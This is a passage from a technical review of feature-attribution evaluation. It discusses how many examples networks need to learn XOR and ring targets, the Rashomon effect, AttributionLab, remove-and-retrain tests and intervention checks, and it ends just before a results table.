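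Ng also proved that logistic regression, a linear classifier, can learn from a number of examples that grows only logarithmically with the number of features if it has an L1 penalty whose strength is chosen on held-out data. With that many examples, it is guaranteed to predict nearly as well as the best logistic model that uses only a few features with weights of limited size. In an experiment with 100 training examples and one relevant feature, adding irrelevant features up to a total of 1,000 hardly affected the L1 version, while the error of the L2 version quickly approached 50%.

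These results fit the pattern in the benchmark, where random forests did best on the ring and LassoNet did best on XOR, but they don't fully explain it. The lower bound applies to a specially chosen worst-case task with a threshold on one feature, and it doesn't establish how hard a ring or an XOR is to learn. An L1-penalised linear model couldn't learn either target, however many examples it had. The theorem also doesn't cover the benchmark's networks, because they were trained with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately and so makes the outcome depend on the choice of axes.

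### How many examples XOR requires

In *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Glasgow (2023) studies XOR data with *d* features, each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the label −*x*₁*x*₂. Glasgow proves that a network with one hidden layer can bring its error on new data close to zero using a number of examples proportional to *d* times a power of log *d*. Tan and colleagues rely on this proof when they compare networks with greedy trees.

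The proof requires a large number of features, small initial weights, and training both layers at the same time. Each training step must also use a fresh batch of more than *d* examples, whereas the benchmark network trained repeatedly on the same 667 points in batches of 64. Glasgow notes that extending the proof to repeated use of a fixed dataset would require different tools. The proof also doesn't cover normally distributed features.

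A matching lower bound shows that a rotationally invariant algorithm with at most *d*/log²*d* examples has an error of at least 3%, averaged over which two features form the XOR. To get below that error, such an algorithm therefore needs an amount of data roughly proportional to *d*. The bound is very weak at the benchmark's sizes, though, because with 2,048 features, *d*/log²*d* is only about 35 examples. The upper bound contains an unspecified power of the logarithm, so neither result determines whether 1,000 rows are enough.

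In the proof, training goes through two phases. At first the network's output is close to zero, and each hidden unit changes almost independently of the others. A unit's weights start out random, so only a fraction of about 1/√*d* of their length lies in the direction that helps with XOR. The gradient makes this part grow exponentially from this small start. The second phase begins once the part is large enough in enough units. Those units get larger output weights, which makes them grow faster still, and they come to dominate the network.

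With a fixed dataset, the first phase has to compete with chance patterns in the data. A rough calculation shows when chance wins. From Glasgow's formula for the start of training, the average push in the useful direction has a typical size of about 0.40/√*d*, measured relative to the unit's output weight. In a sample of *n* points, random variation adds a push of about 0.71/√*n* in any given direction. The two are equal when

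*n* = π*d*

For features spread evenly between −1 and 1, as in the benchmark, the same calculation gives *n* = 5.6*d*. With 667 points, chance should therefore overtake the XOR signal at about 120 features. The ring signal comes from the relation between the label and the square of each feature, and is only about a quarter as strong. A signal that weak needs about 16 times as many points, so chance should overtake it at about 7 features.

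These estimates are surprisingly close to the 64 and 8 features that the attribution scores suggest. Part of the agreement must be luck, because the calculation covers only the first step of training and ignores the second hidden layer. But it may explain why the ring was harder for the networks, even though each ring feature is informative on its own. A method like mutual information can use that signal directly, but the signal barely affects the network's first training steps.

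A network whose weights barely move from their initial values, as happens under some training set-ups, needs on the order of *d*² examples to learn XOR, rather than *d*. With 2,048 features, that is about 4 million examples. Researchers have conjectured that standard training needs about *d*^(*k* − 1) examples to learn the parity of *k* features, when *k* is at least 2. This would mean about *d* examples for XOR and *d*² for a parity of three features.

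### Newer networks

LAFS ("learnable attention for feature selection"), a recent method based on neural networks, had trouble with a parity of three features even when there were few decoys. It trains two networks together. The first gives each feature of a data point a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and the second predicts the label from the features multiplied by those weights. A penalty encourages the first network to concentrate the weight on a few features. After training, a feature's score is its average weight over the training points.

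*LAFS* (Topçuoğlu, Evren and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on 15 features drawn from a bell curve. The label depends on whether the product of the first three is positive, so no single feature or pair of features helps predict it. The table shows how many of the three relevant features each method found, averaged over 50 repetitions. Picking three features at random would find 0.6 of them on average.

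| Data points | LAFS | Mutual information | Recursive elimination with LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| 500 | 1.22 | 0.56 | 2.12 |
| 1,000 | 2.16 | 0.44 | 3.00 |
| 2,000 | 2.18 | 0.52 | 3.00 |
| 5,000 | 1.78 | 0.62 | 2.98 |

LightGBM builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier trees. Recursive elimination drops features step by step, like the backward selection that Athanasakis and colleagues tested on XOR.

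Topçuoğlu and colleagues conclude that LAFS needs more samples than the trees to converge fully. Their results don't support this, because LAFS found fewer relevant features with 5,000 points than with 1,000. The averages also overstate how well LAFS did, since two features of a three-way parity are useless without the third. A separate classifier trained on the features LAFS chose had an area under the ROC curve of 0.69 with 1,000 points and 0.58 with 5,000. If that classifier was near perfect with all three features and at chance otherwise, LAFS found all three in roughly 38% of the repetitions with 1,000 points and 17% with 5,000.

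More data should reduce chance patterns, so the decline points to another problem in training or in the weights that LAFS uses as scores. The accuracy figures are for the separate classifier, so they don't show whether LAFS's own network never learned the parity or learned it but gave misleading weights.

Another approach is to use a network that needs no training on the table, such as TabPFN. Its developers trained it once, on millions of artificial tables. It takes a new table's labelled rows and the rows to predict as input, and produces predictions without changing its weights. It therefore can't memorise noise the way the benchmark's networks did, although its predictions could still depend on chance patterns in the labelled rows.

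The best evidence that TabPFN can ignore decoys comes from *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (Hu and Ghelichi, 2026). It tested TabPFN on 1,500 labelled rows with two informative features, increasing the total number of features from 4 to 512. The area under the ROC curve was 0.974 with 8 features and stayed high throughout. In every reported test with random decoys, the two informative features ranked first and second in attention, the internal weights that control how much the network draws on each feature. SHAP identified the same two features in the 8-feature table.

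The steady predictions are stronger evidence than the attention ranking, because a feature can get a lot of attention without having much effect on the output. But each of the two informative features may have carried some information about the target on its own, so the result doesn't show that TabPFN could find an XOR among as many irrelevant features.

There is less evidence on XOR-like targets. *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?* (McCarter, 2025) reports that the second version of TabPFN "seems to approximately learn the parity function". The first version had failed on a related task in which the labels alternated along a single feature. On a wide table of real data, with 57 tissue samples and 22,283 gene measurements, the first version came close to logistic regression at recognising cancer. Linear models usually do well on such data, so the result is little evidence of how it handles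 interactions.

Nobody seems to have published a test of a pretrained tabular model on XOR with hundreds of irrelevant features. Success would show that a network can pick out the two relevant features from 1,000 rows if it has learned from other tables what real patterns usually look like. Such a model would also allow a much fairer test of attribution methods than a network that never learned the target.

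## Can a network predict well and still ignore the features its data were built on?

A network that has only fitted noise predicts held-out points badly, so a researcher can spot the problem by checking its accuracy on them. This check is less reliable when the network has learned one part of the target and ignores the rest.

In the RING+XOR dataset, a point is positive if it lies in the ring (about 31% of points) or satisfies the XOR part (about 30%). Suppose a network has learned the ring perfectly and ignores both XOR features. It answers "positive" inside the ring and "negative" everywhere else, so its only mistakes are the points outside the ring that satisfy the XOR part:

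0.69 × 0.30 ≈ 0.21

The network is right on about 79% of points. A network that has learned only the XOR part would be right on about 78%, because it misclassifies the points that only the ring makes positive, which are 0.70 × 0.31 ≈ 22% of all points.

A perfectly faithful attribution method would give the ring-only network's two ring features high scores and every other feature zero. But the data-level ground truth includes the two XOR features as well. These would tie with the decoys at zero, so with many decoys the method's best-*p* score would be about 50%. A method that wrongly credited all four features would score 100%.

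Someone who knows how RING+XOR was made can tell that 79% accuracy is too low, because its labels contain no noise and a perfect classifier would always be right. Low accuracy is harder to interpret when the labels are noisy. In RING+XOR+SUM, noise in the sum limits even an ideal classifier to about 94%, and a model that ignores both XOR features can still reach about 81%. With real data, nobody knows the highest accuracy a classifier could reach.

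The shortfall also doesn't show which features a network ignores. In RING+XOR, a network that ignores one XOR feature does no better than one that ignores both. Outside the ring, the remaining XOR feature never raises the chance of a positive label above 43%, so the best answer there is always "negative". Ignoring one ring feature also leaves an accuracy of about 79%. The networks of Passemiers and colleagues tended to find the XOR features and their forests the ring features, so a network and a forest could have nearly the same accuracy on RING+XOR without using any of the same relevant features.

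### Equally accurate models

The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film in which several witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Many models can be about equally accurate on a dataset while using different information. Later work made the idea precise by defining the Rashomon set, which contains every model *f* of a given type whose error *L*(*f*) is within a small tolerance ε of the best one:

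*L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(best) + ε

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, looked for such differences among networks of the same design. They trained pools of 100 networks on each of five datasets, varying one source of randomness at a time: the initial weights, the order of the training examples, or dropout, which switches off random units during training. They then compared the attributions of pairs of networks that gave the same answer to the same input. On the tabular datasets, varying the initial weights generally produced the least agreement about the top features. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models of different types and also found that identical predictions can come with different attributions.

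These studies can't show how often equally accurate models use different features, because their evidence comes from attribution methods. An unstable method could give different scores to two networks that use the same features. Apicella and colleagues say that agreement between attributions doesn't support any causal claim about how the networks work.

The plain XOR target is protected against partial learning, since one of its features without the other predicts nothing. Any network that is right on clearly more than half of new points must use both. The accuracy also sets a limit on how little it can use them. Suppose a network is right on a share *a* of all points. Take a point and mirror its first feature about one half, so that 0.1 becomes 0.9. The correct label always flips. If the network gives the same answer to both versions, it is right on exactly one of them. If its answer changes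 for a share *m* of points, its accuracy can be at most *m* + (1 − *m*)/2, and therefore

*m* ≥ 2*a* − 1

A network with 95% accuracy must change its answer for at least 90% of points when either XOR feature is mirrored.

By a similar argument, the decoys can have only limited influence. Replacing all of a point's decoys with new random values leaves the correct label unchanged, so if the network's answer changes, one of its two answers is wrong. At accuracy *a*, this can happen for at most 2(1 − *a*) of points, or 10% when accuracy is 95%. The same limit applies to the ring. The ring also guards against partial learning nearly as well as XOR does, because one ring feature alone allows an accuracy of only about 64%.

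These limits apply to the network's yes/no answers, not to the numerical output that attribution methods usually explain. They also become too loose to be useful as accuracy falls. At 60% accuracy, a network might change its answer for only 20% of points when an XOR feature is mirrored, and for as many as 80% when the decoys are replaced.

### AttributionLab

Researchers who test attribution methods on trained networks usually assume that a network with perfect accuracy has learned the designed features. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) give a counterexample, a network trained on two images, one for each class. The first image had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one at the top left edge. The second had a circle in the centre and another at the lower right edge. Both objects in each image were designed to be relevant.

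The network classified both images correctly. Zhang and colleagues then split each image into two, one with only the central object and one with only the edge object. The network was still right on all the images with edge objects, but on only half of those with central objects, which is what guessing would give. They conclude that it had learned to rely on the edge objects and completely ignore the central ones.

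Two training images are enough to show that this can happen, but not to estimate how often it does. The result also doesn't prove that the network ignored the central objects. Images without an edge object were new to the network, and the object's absence may have pushed the output so far towards one class that a small effect of the central object could not change the answer.

Their solution is to design both the data and the network, whose weights they set by hand. In the main test, each image contains several patches of different colours on a uniform background, and the network must output the patch colour that covers the most pixels. It detects each colour, then counts that colour's pixels.

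The colour detector is built from ordinary network units that output *R*(*z*), which is *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. For a whole number *x*, the function

*G*ᵢ(*x*) = *R*(*R*(*x* − *i*) − *R*(*x* − *i* − 1))

is 1 if *x* is greater than *i* and 0 otherwise. Subtracting *G*ᵢ from *G*ᵢ₋₁ gives 1 only when *x* is exactly *i*. The network applies such a check to the red, green and blue values of each pixel, adds the three results, subtracts 2 and applies *R* again. The outcome is 1 only if all three values match the chosen colour. Further layers add up the matches, and the last step compares the totals, so pixels of one colour count against the others. One version of the network has 17 layers and 675,033 weights, which makes it comparable in size to a small trained image classifier.

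Adding or removing any coloured pixel changes the output, and each pixel of a given colour has the same effect, so the ground truth is all the pixels in the patches. Zhang and colleagues measured precision, the share of the total attribution that falls on those pixels, and recall, which is high when the method gives all of them high scores. They combined the two in an F₁ score, which is high only if both precision and recall are high, and counted 0.5 or more as a pass.

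The results depended heavily on the settings of each method:

- Integrated gradients failed when its baseline was a black image, the usual choice, and passed when its baseline was the true background colour, a very dark grey. Occlusion, a form of ablation that covers parts of the image, also needed the true background colour to pass.
- DeepSHAP, an approximation of Shapley values for neural networks, passed when the sign of the scores was ignored. It failed when it had to distinguish pixels that counted for a colour from those that counted against it.
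- LIME treats groups of neighbouring pixels as single features, and its result depended on which program formed the groups. It failed with one program and passed with two others, and only one of those two also passed at a stricter threshold of 0.6.

The failure with a black baseline is weaker evidence against the methods than it seems. Changing a background pixel to one of the patch colours would alter the count, so the background pixels are used features too. The ground truth leaves them out because it treats the background colour as the absence of a feature, whereas a method with a black baseline compares the background colour with black. In some versions of the network, turning a background pixel black changes the output, so a score for the background describes a real effect.

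### Unfamiliar inputs

Some researchers test attributions without a ground truth by altering the input and measuring how the output changes. The insertion test starts from an empty image and adds the highest-scoring pixels first. If the scores are right, the output should rise quickly. The deletion test removes pixels in the same order. Sensitivity-N removes random groups of pixels and checks whether the change in output matches the sum of their scores. But an image with half its pixels missing is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may respond to it unpredictably.

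Zhang and colleagues could control this because they had built the network. In one version, they added channels that respond to any colour except those of the patch and background, and connected these channels at random to the counting layers. In the other, unfamiliar colours had no effect. For each version, they ranked the attribution methods by each test and compared each ranking with the ground-truth ranking. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

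| Test | Unfamiliar colours disturb the output | Unfamiliar colours have no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 |

When unfamiliar colours disturbed the network, the insertion ranking was unrelated to the true one. It didn't match the true one very well in the other version either, so unfamiliar inputs explain only part of the disagreement. The correlations are uncertain because each compares two rankings of only a few methods. The size of the drop also depends on how strongly the designers connected the extra channels, so it doesn't measure how much the same problem affects trained networks.

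Setting the weights by hand makes it clear what the network uses, but the results may not apply to trained networks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network doesn't fully resemble a trained one. For example, each number check responds only to values within one unit of its target, on a scale from 0 to 255. Most small changes in colour therefore don't change the output, which puts gradient-based methods at a disadvantage, and training would be unlikely to produce such a function. The study also covers only image tasks and two standard kinds of layer, and leaves out transformers, the design behind most language models.

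The test is also one-sided by design. Failing on one network shows that an attribution method isn't always faithful on networks of that type, but passing on one doesn't show that it would pass on others.

### Redundant evidence

The same problem occurs with graph networks, which classify networks of connected points such as molecules. A standard test plants a small pattern of connections, or motif, in a random graph and assigns the class based on the motif. The explanation should then highlight the motif. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) criticised the existing versions of this test.

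*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) summarises their objections. Suppose motif A marks one class and motif B the other. A network can answer "A" by default and check only for B, so it never uses motif A and a faithful explanation would not highlight it. A network may also need only part of a motif. For instance, the roof is enough to identify a house-shaped motif if the rest of the graph contains no triangles. A trivial rule, such as always highlighting the nearest neighbours, can also do well on some tests without reflecting anything about the network. Their last objection is what Akhavan Rahnama calls the blame problem.

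Faber and colleagues also reject testing explanations on real graphs by deleting the highlighted part and checking whether the output changes. If a graph contains two motifs and either is enough to determine its class, this test fails for the same reason it fails on the OR function.

The same thing happens in RING+XOR even with a network that has learned the whole target. About 9% of all points, or 18% of the positive ones, lie in the ring and satisfy the XOR part. If the network's output is equally high whether one or both parts are satisfied, changing one part's features at such a point has no effect, so a method that changes one feature at a time gives all four features a score of zero. Most positive points satisfy only one part, so averaging over the dataset would still reveal the features.

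Faber and colleagues built three artificial datasets meant to avoid these problems. Chaszczewicz reports that gradient methods had mixed results on them, two methods designed for graphs did poorly, and no method did well on all three. The best method differed across later comparisons that followed Faber and colleagues' advice, and in one of them it also varied with the dataset and the type of network.

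### Easy features and hard ones

When a target can be predicted in more than one way, training tends to favour the way that is easier to learn. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) tested this in *What shapes feature representations?* with 32 on/off inputs. The first 16 contained an easy pattern, which a weighted sum could detect, and the other 16 contained an XOR-like pattern that agreed with the label 90% of the time. The researchers varied how often the easy pattern agreed with the label, from 50% (chance) to 100%.

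Small networks were trained on 256 examples and then tested on data in which either the easy pattern or the XOR-like pattern no longer predicted the label, so a network that relied on the other pattern would still do well. When the easy pattern was unreliable, the networks relied on the XOR-like one. But they had switched to the easy pattern by the time its accuracy reached 80%, even though the XOR-like pattern was 90% accurate. A network that used only the easy pattern would be 80% accurate, and someone who saw only the data would have no reason to expect 90%.

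A network can ignore one of two patterns without losing accuracy when both are perfectly reliable. In a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues, each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a vehicle. One class always had a zero and a car, and the other a one and a truck. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that every network they trained relied entirely on the digit, and that replacing the vehicle did not change its answers. This is stronger evidence than the two training images in *AttributionLab*, because the networks had a large dataset and the effect survived changes in their size and training. The 2026 work also reports that analyzing the most important components of networks' weights makes it possible to find some that do use the vehicle, so networks often, but not always, ignore the harder pattern.

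More data can change which patterns a network uses. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest total description:

total length = length of the model + length of the labels given the model

Using a complicated pattern makes the model longer but the labels easier to describe. With few examples, this shortens the description of the labels by less than it lengthens the model, so a simple shortcut is the best choice until there are enough examples to reverse the balance. In a partly artificial test, networks switched from the shortcut to the complicated pattern much as this theory predicts.

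However, the theory doesn't explain why the benchmark networks failed on wide tables. In RING+XOR, describing the labels from the ring features alone still takes about 0.6 bits per point, so adding the XOR part would save about 600 bits over 1,000 points. Naming the two XOR features among 2,048 takes only 21 bits, and the rule itself is short. The shortest description would therefore include the XOR part, but training didn't find it.

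Which rules are easy to learn also depends on the type of network. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared plain networks like those in the benchmark with transformers on parity rules of increasing length. In each task, about half of the inputs determined the label and the rest were decoys. Transformers coped better with noisy labels but had trouble learning long rules, even when those rules predicted the label very well. The plain networks overfitted noisy data more easily but kept improving on long rules as they got more data. With a fixed number of training steps, more data sometimes made the transformers less accurate, because they learned more slowly.

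The comparison suggests that two networks trained on the same dataset can use different features, so a list of the features one network uses may be wrong for another. It doesn't isolate the effect of the design, because the transformers had about 35 times as many weights and used different training settings.

### Is it enough to keep only the correct predictions?

A simple precaution is to grade explanations only where the network gave the right answer. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, does this on the grounds that a network may have used other features to reach a wrong answer. The study introduces a new attribution method, AGOP-IxG, and compares it with four others on three artificial tasks, each with 20 features and 5,000 points. In the interaction task, the label is whichever of these three scores is highest after adding some random noise:

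*s*₀ = *x*₀*x*₁ + *x*₂

*s*₁ = *x*₃*x*₄ + *x*₅

*s*₂ = *x*₀*x*₃ + *x*₁*x*₄

The other 14 features are decoys. The correct attribution for a point is input×gradient applied to the true score, with each feature measured from its average value.

Keeping only correct predictions doesn't solve the problem in RING+XOR. The ring-only network is wrong exactly where the XOR part alone makes a point positive, so the filter removes the points that would show that the network doesn't use the XOR features. It keeps the 48% of points that lie outside both parts. The network correctly labels these points negative without using the XOR features, even though changing those features could make the true label positive. A test that requires the XOR features in the explanation would still mark a faithful method as wrong.

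Even a network that classifies every point correctly can differ from the true function in its gradients. If we added the same quantity, say 5*x*₅, to all three scores in the interaction task, the same score would still be highest, so no label would change. But every score's gradient with respect to *x*₅ would change, and so would the "correct" attributions. So the labels don't determine the gradients that the test treats as the truth.

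The networks in Katakam's study also made some errors. On the interaction task, the network was 100% accurate on the training data but only 84.0% accurate on the test data. Katakam attributes the gap to noise in the labels, which no classifier could predict. But the network matched every noisy training label, so it fitted the noise as well as the rule. A rough calculation, assuming separate noise for each score, puts an ideal classifier's test accuracy at about 90%, so some of the errors probably come from overfitting.

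In the main result, AGOP-IxG gave 40% of its attribution to the decoys, compared with 50% for SHAP, 53% for integrated gradients, 54% for input×gradient and 63% for LIME. Spreading the scores evenly over all 20 features would put 70% on the decoys. All of the attribution to decoys would be error if the network had learned only the true rule, but some of it is faithful if the network used the decoys to fit the noisy labels and still depends on them at test points that it gets right.

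AGOP-IxG calculates the network's gradient at many training points and finds the directions in which it is consistently large. When it explains a new point, it strengthens the part of the gradient that lies in those directions and removes the weakest components as noise. If the network responds to a decoy near that point, this filter may remove a real effect. The explanation would then match the rule that generated the data more closely and score higher on the test, but it would describe the network less accurately. To find out which explanation is more faithful, someone would have to alter the decoys and measure the network's response.

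## How can one find out which inputs a network uses without trusting the explanation?

The simplest way is an intervention, which means changing one feature of a data point, running the network again and checking whether the output changes.

On ring and XOR targets, a good replacement for a feature's value is a new random number between 0 and 1. The features are independent, so the altered point is as typical of the data as the original, unlike a photograph with part of it erased. The researcher also knows how a perfect network would behave. Redrawing either relevant feature would change its answer for 50% of points on plain XOR and about 42% on the plain ring, while redrawing a decoy would change none of its answers.

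The result depends on the size of the change. If the researcher lowered a relevant feature by 0.01 instead of redrawing it, a perfect network would change its answer for only 1% of XOR points and about 3% of ring points, all right beside the boundary. A small step measures the slope near a point, so it can miss an effect elsewhere in the feature's range that a redraw could reveal.

Redrawing a single feature can also miss an "or" rule, just as ablation does at the 9% of RING+XOR points that satisfy both parts. To explain one of those predictions, the researcher has to change features from both parts at once. Over a whole dataset, single redraws are usually enough. If a feature affects the answer in one combination in a hundred, 1,000 redraws will almost certainly reveal it. If 1,000 redraws change nothing, the feature may still have an effect, but it must be rare or small.

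### Checks that resemble the methods they grade

Ablation methods also compute their scores by intervening on the inputs, so one that used the same replacement values as the check would match the check perfectly by construction. This is harmless if the question is only whether the network uses a feature, but it is a problem when researchers rank methods by how closely their scores match the size of the changes the check measures.

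Miró-Nicolau and colleagues graded nine methods against interventions on images, time series and tables, with six of the nine on tables. Their table has three features, all relevant, and no decoys. Each feature takes one of 101 values from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.01, and a point is positive when

0.5 sin(π*x*₁/2) + 0.25 sin(π*x*₂/2) + 0.125 sin(π*x*₃/2) > 0.6

They trained a network with three layers of 128 units on about 4 million points, and it reached an F₁ score of 0.98. Only about 1.03 million different inputs exist, so the training data could cover nearly all of them. For each test point, they lowered one feature by one step and took the change in the network's output as that feature's true importance. This keeps every altered point on the grid and requires no choice of baseline.

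The similarity score in the table below adds up the overlap between the true and the estimated shares of importance, so 1 means identical shares. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0 for identical shares and grows as they differ more.

| Method | Similarity | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.980 | 0.092 |
| LORE | 0.784 | 1.204 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.642 | 1.983 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.636 | 2.011 |
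| KernelSHAP | 0.601 | 2.315 |
| LIME | 0.560 | 3.806 |

(LORE fits a small decision tree to the network's answers on artificial points near the input.)

The gradient's lead is almost built into the check, because the change over a step of 0.01 is very nearly the gradient times 0.01. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and KernelSHAP measured something different, since they compared each input with a baseline of zero. The scores are also hard to interpret without a reference level. Where the three features have equal values, their true shares under the formula are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and an explanation that gave each feature one third would have a similarity of 0.76, which is higher than most of the methods averaged.

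The other two kinds of data, time series and images, give mixed evidence on whether a check favours explanation methods that work the way it does. In both, the interventions removed whole parts of a bird's outline. On time series, the best method was RISE, which also works by masking segments, with a similarity of 0.522. On images, gradient methods scored slightly higher than RISE, but all six methods scored between 0.29 and 0.38, and their scores varied a lot from picture to picture.

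Developers can also tune an explanation method to the tests used to evaluate it. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, discuss DiffIG, a variant of integrated gradients that chooses its path using a reward trained on the same insertion and deletion tests later used to evaluate it. The tuning seems to have achieved little, since DiffIG kept 96–99% of its best score with the guidance switched off. In their own tests on photographs, they replaced the black baseline of integrated gradients with random noise, which cut its average deletion score from 0.264 to 0.127 (lower is better). Part of this improvement may come from how the deletion test filled removed pixels. It used the average colour, which is closer to the middle of the noise than to black.

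### Removing features and retraining

Another approach is to remove the features that an explanation names, train a new network without them and see how much accuracy falls. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues introduced the best-known version, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They replaced the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image with the average colour. They then trained five networks from scratch and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing random pixels.

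Retraining avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in a large set of photographs, the accuracy of a network trained on intact pictures fell from 77% to 0.5%. New networks trained on the damaged pictures reached 64%, so most of the first drop came from the pictures being unfamiliar rather than from lost information. When they used retraining to test methods that rank pixels by importance, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking.

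The retrained network is not the one that the method explained. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a network that uses only *x*₁, on data where *x*₂ would predict the label equally well. An explanation that names *x*₁ is correct, but it scores badly because the retrained network switches to *x*₂ and its accuracy stays the same. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, point out that retraining avoids testing a model on unfamiliar inputs but changes the model being tested. *GANMEX* (2020), which proposes new baselines for explaining image classifiers, concludes that ROAR indicates the key features in the dataset more than what a particular model does.

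An artificial example that Hooker and colleagues use to support ROAR also illustrates the objection to it. The example uses a linear model with 16 features, 4 of them informative. They removed the features in the worst possible order, uninformative ones first. Accuracy soon fell without retraining, but with retraining it held until they began removing the informative features. All 16 features contain the same random disturbance, and the best linear model gives weight to the uninformative ones to cancel it. The original model therefore did use them, and the early fall described it correctly, although Hooker and colleagues count that fall as an error of the older test, which does not retrain.

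Substitution can happen even in RING+XOR, where the features are independent. Suppose a network has learned only the ring and is about 79% accurate, and a faithful explanation names the two ring features. If one removes those features and trains a new network, it can learn the XOR part instead and reach about 78%. Because accuracy barely changes, the explanation looks worthless even though it is faithful.

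In plain XOR, no other feature can substitute for the two relevant ones, so if either is removed, no retrained network can beat 50% accuracy, whatever the original network used. Retraining therefore only identifies the features that determine the label, which the researcher already knew. On the widest tables it can't do even that, because the networks are close to 50% before any feature is removed.

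*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) proves that an explanation can even get a better ROAR score by losing all its information about the network. The proof uses two on/off features, with the label equal to the first. Suppose the network is equally likely to rely on either feature, and a faithful explanation names the one it uses. Removing the named feature then destroys the information about the label only half the time. A rule that always names the first feature, regardless of which one the network uses, destroys that information every time and therefore scores better.

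Song and colleagues found that blurring the attribution maps for photographs lowered the retrained accuracy in 76 of 81 comparisons, although blurring can't add information about the network. With a blurred map, the test removes solid patches, which damages a picture more than removing scattered pixels does. This bias shouldn't affect ring and XOR tables, because their shuffled columns have no neighbours to blur.

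### Data on which accuracy requires the feature

Researchers can also build the data so that a network cannot be accurate without a particular feature. Zhou and colleagues did this by damaging the labels of real data. They kept each label with probability *r* and flipped it otherwise, then planted a new feature, such as a watermark, that matched the new labels. A network that ignores the planted feature has an expected accuracy of at most

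max(*r*, 1 − *r*)

If *r* is 0.5, the original picture does not predict the label, so any accuracy well above 50% must come from the planted feature. A network could exceed 50% by luck on a finite test set, but reaching 95% on 200 test images that way would be as unlikely as getting at least 190 heads in 200 coin tosses.

One experiment used photographs of bird species that are easy to confuse, with 1,000 training images per species. Researchers trained 100 networks, each on a random pair of species and a random planted feature: a watermark, blurring around the edges, a darker centre, a stripe with altered colours or a stripe of noise. For the 70 networks that were more than 95% accurate, they measured how much of the attribution fell inside the altered region, where nearly all of it should be.

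None of the five attribution methods did this consistently. SHAP did best, placing 69% of its attribution inside regions that covered 40% of the image on average, so a random map would have scored about 40%. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, although a network can legitimately base a prediction on either. If one class has a watermark at the top and the other at the bottom, a network may check only the top, so Zhou and colleagues counted attribution to either place as correct.

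They ran a similar test on beer reviews, which they labeled positive or negative at random. They changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. The networks were over 97% accurate, so they must have used the articles. People sometimes treat attention weights as an explanation, but the articles got only 8.6% of the networks' attention weights while making up 7.9% of the words.

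Zhou and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for assuming that a network will use a feature if it predicts the label. In Adebayo and colleagues' benchmark, dogs and birds appeared on different kinds of background, and the background alone was treated as the correct explanation. When Zhou and colleagues trained a network on that data, it was accurate when shown only the backgrounds, only the animals, or both together.

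Their other target is the benchmark of Yang and Kim, who pasted objects into photographs of ten kinds of scene. In one test, Yang and Kim put a dog in every bamboo forest and intended it to matter more when fewer other scenes had dogs. When only bamboo forests had dogs, removing the dog lowered accuracy on them from 97% to 78%. When all ten kinds of scene had dogs, removing it lowered accuracy from 95% to 93%. So the network used the dog, but still recognised most forests without it. The size of the drop is hard to interpret, because the training images included no bamboo forests without dogs.

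Ring and XOR targets give similar guarantees without any damage to the labels. On RING+XOR, for example, ignoring even one relevant feature limits accuracy to about 79.5%, so 85% accuracy on enough new points proves that a network uses all four. (The limit applies to accuracy, not to the area under the ROC curve, which is what Passemiers and colleagues report.)

A network covered by the guarantee may still use some decoys too. The guarantee doesn't cover inaccurate networks, which include most of the benchmark's networks on wide tables.

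### Testing on the true function and on the fitted model

In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, Oh (2026) runs the whole test twice, applying the explanation method first to the true formula, as if it were a trained model, and then to models fitted to data from that formula. Errors that appear only on the fitted models involve the model in some way.

Oh fitted a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network to 3,000 slightly noisy examples of each of eight formulas. Each formula has eight input features, and one of the formulas is the XOR of *x*₁ and *x*₂ plus 0.5*x*₃.

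The explanation method compares the point *x* with random rows *z* from the training data. For feature *i*, it averages two differences over these rows:

in-context effect = *v*(*x*) − *v*(*x* with *z*ᵢ)

standalone effect = *v*(*z* with *x*ᵢ) − *v*(*z*)

Here *v* is the model's output. The in-context effect is the drop in average output caused by the redraw described earlier, and the interaction effect is the in-context effect minus the standalone effect. At a positive point of plain XOR, the output is 1. Redrawing *x*₁ lowers the average output to ½, so the in-context effect is ½. Putting *x*₁ into random rows leaves their average output at ½, so the standalone effect is 0. The interaction effect is therefore ½, which is all of the in-context effect.

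To find out which features interact, Oh gives every pair a score:

*v*(*x*) − *v*(*x* with *z*ᵢ) − *v*(*x* with *z*ⱼ) + *v*(*x* with *z*ᵢ and *z*ⱼ)

At the same XOR point, the relevant pair scores 1 − ½ − ½ + ½ = ½. A relevant feature paired with a decoy scores 1 − ½ − 1 + ½ = 0. If a formula contains *k* interacting pairs, the recovery score is the fraction of those pairs that rank among the *k* highest-scoring pairs. The table gives averages over the seven formulas with interactions and includes k-SII, an existing method that extends Shapley values to pairs.

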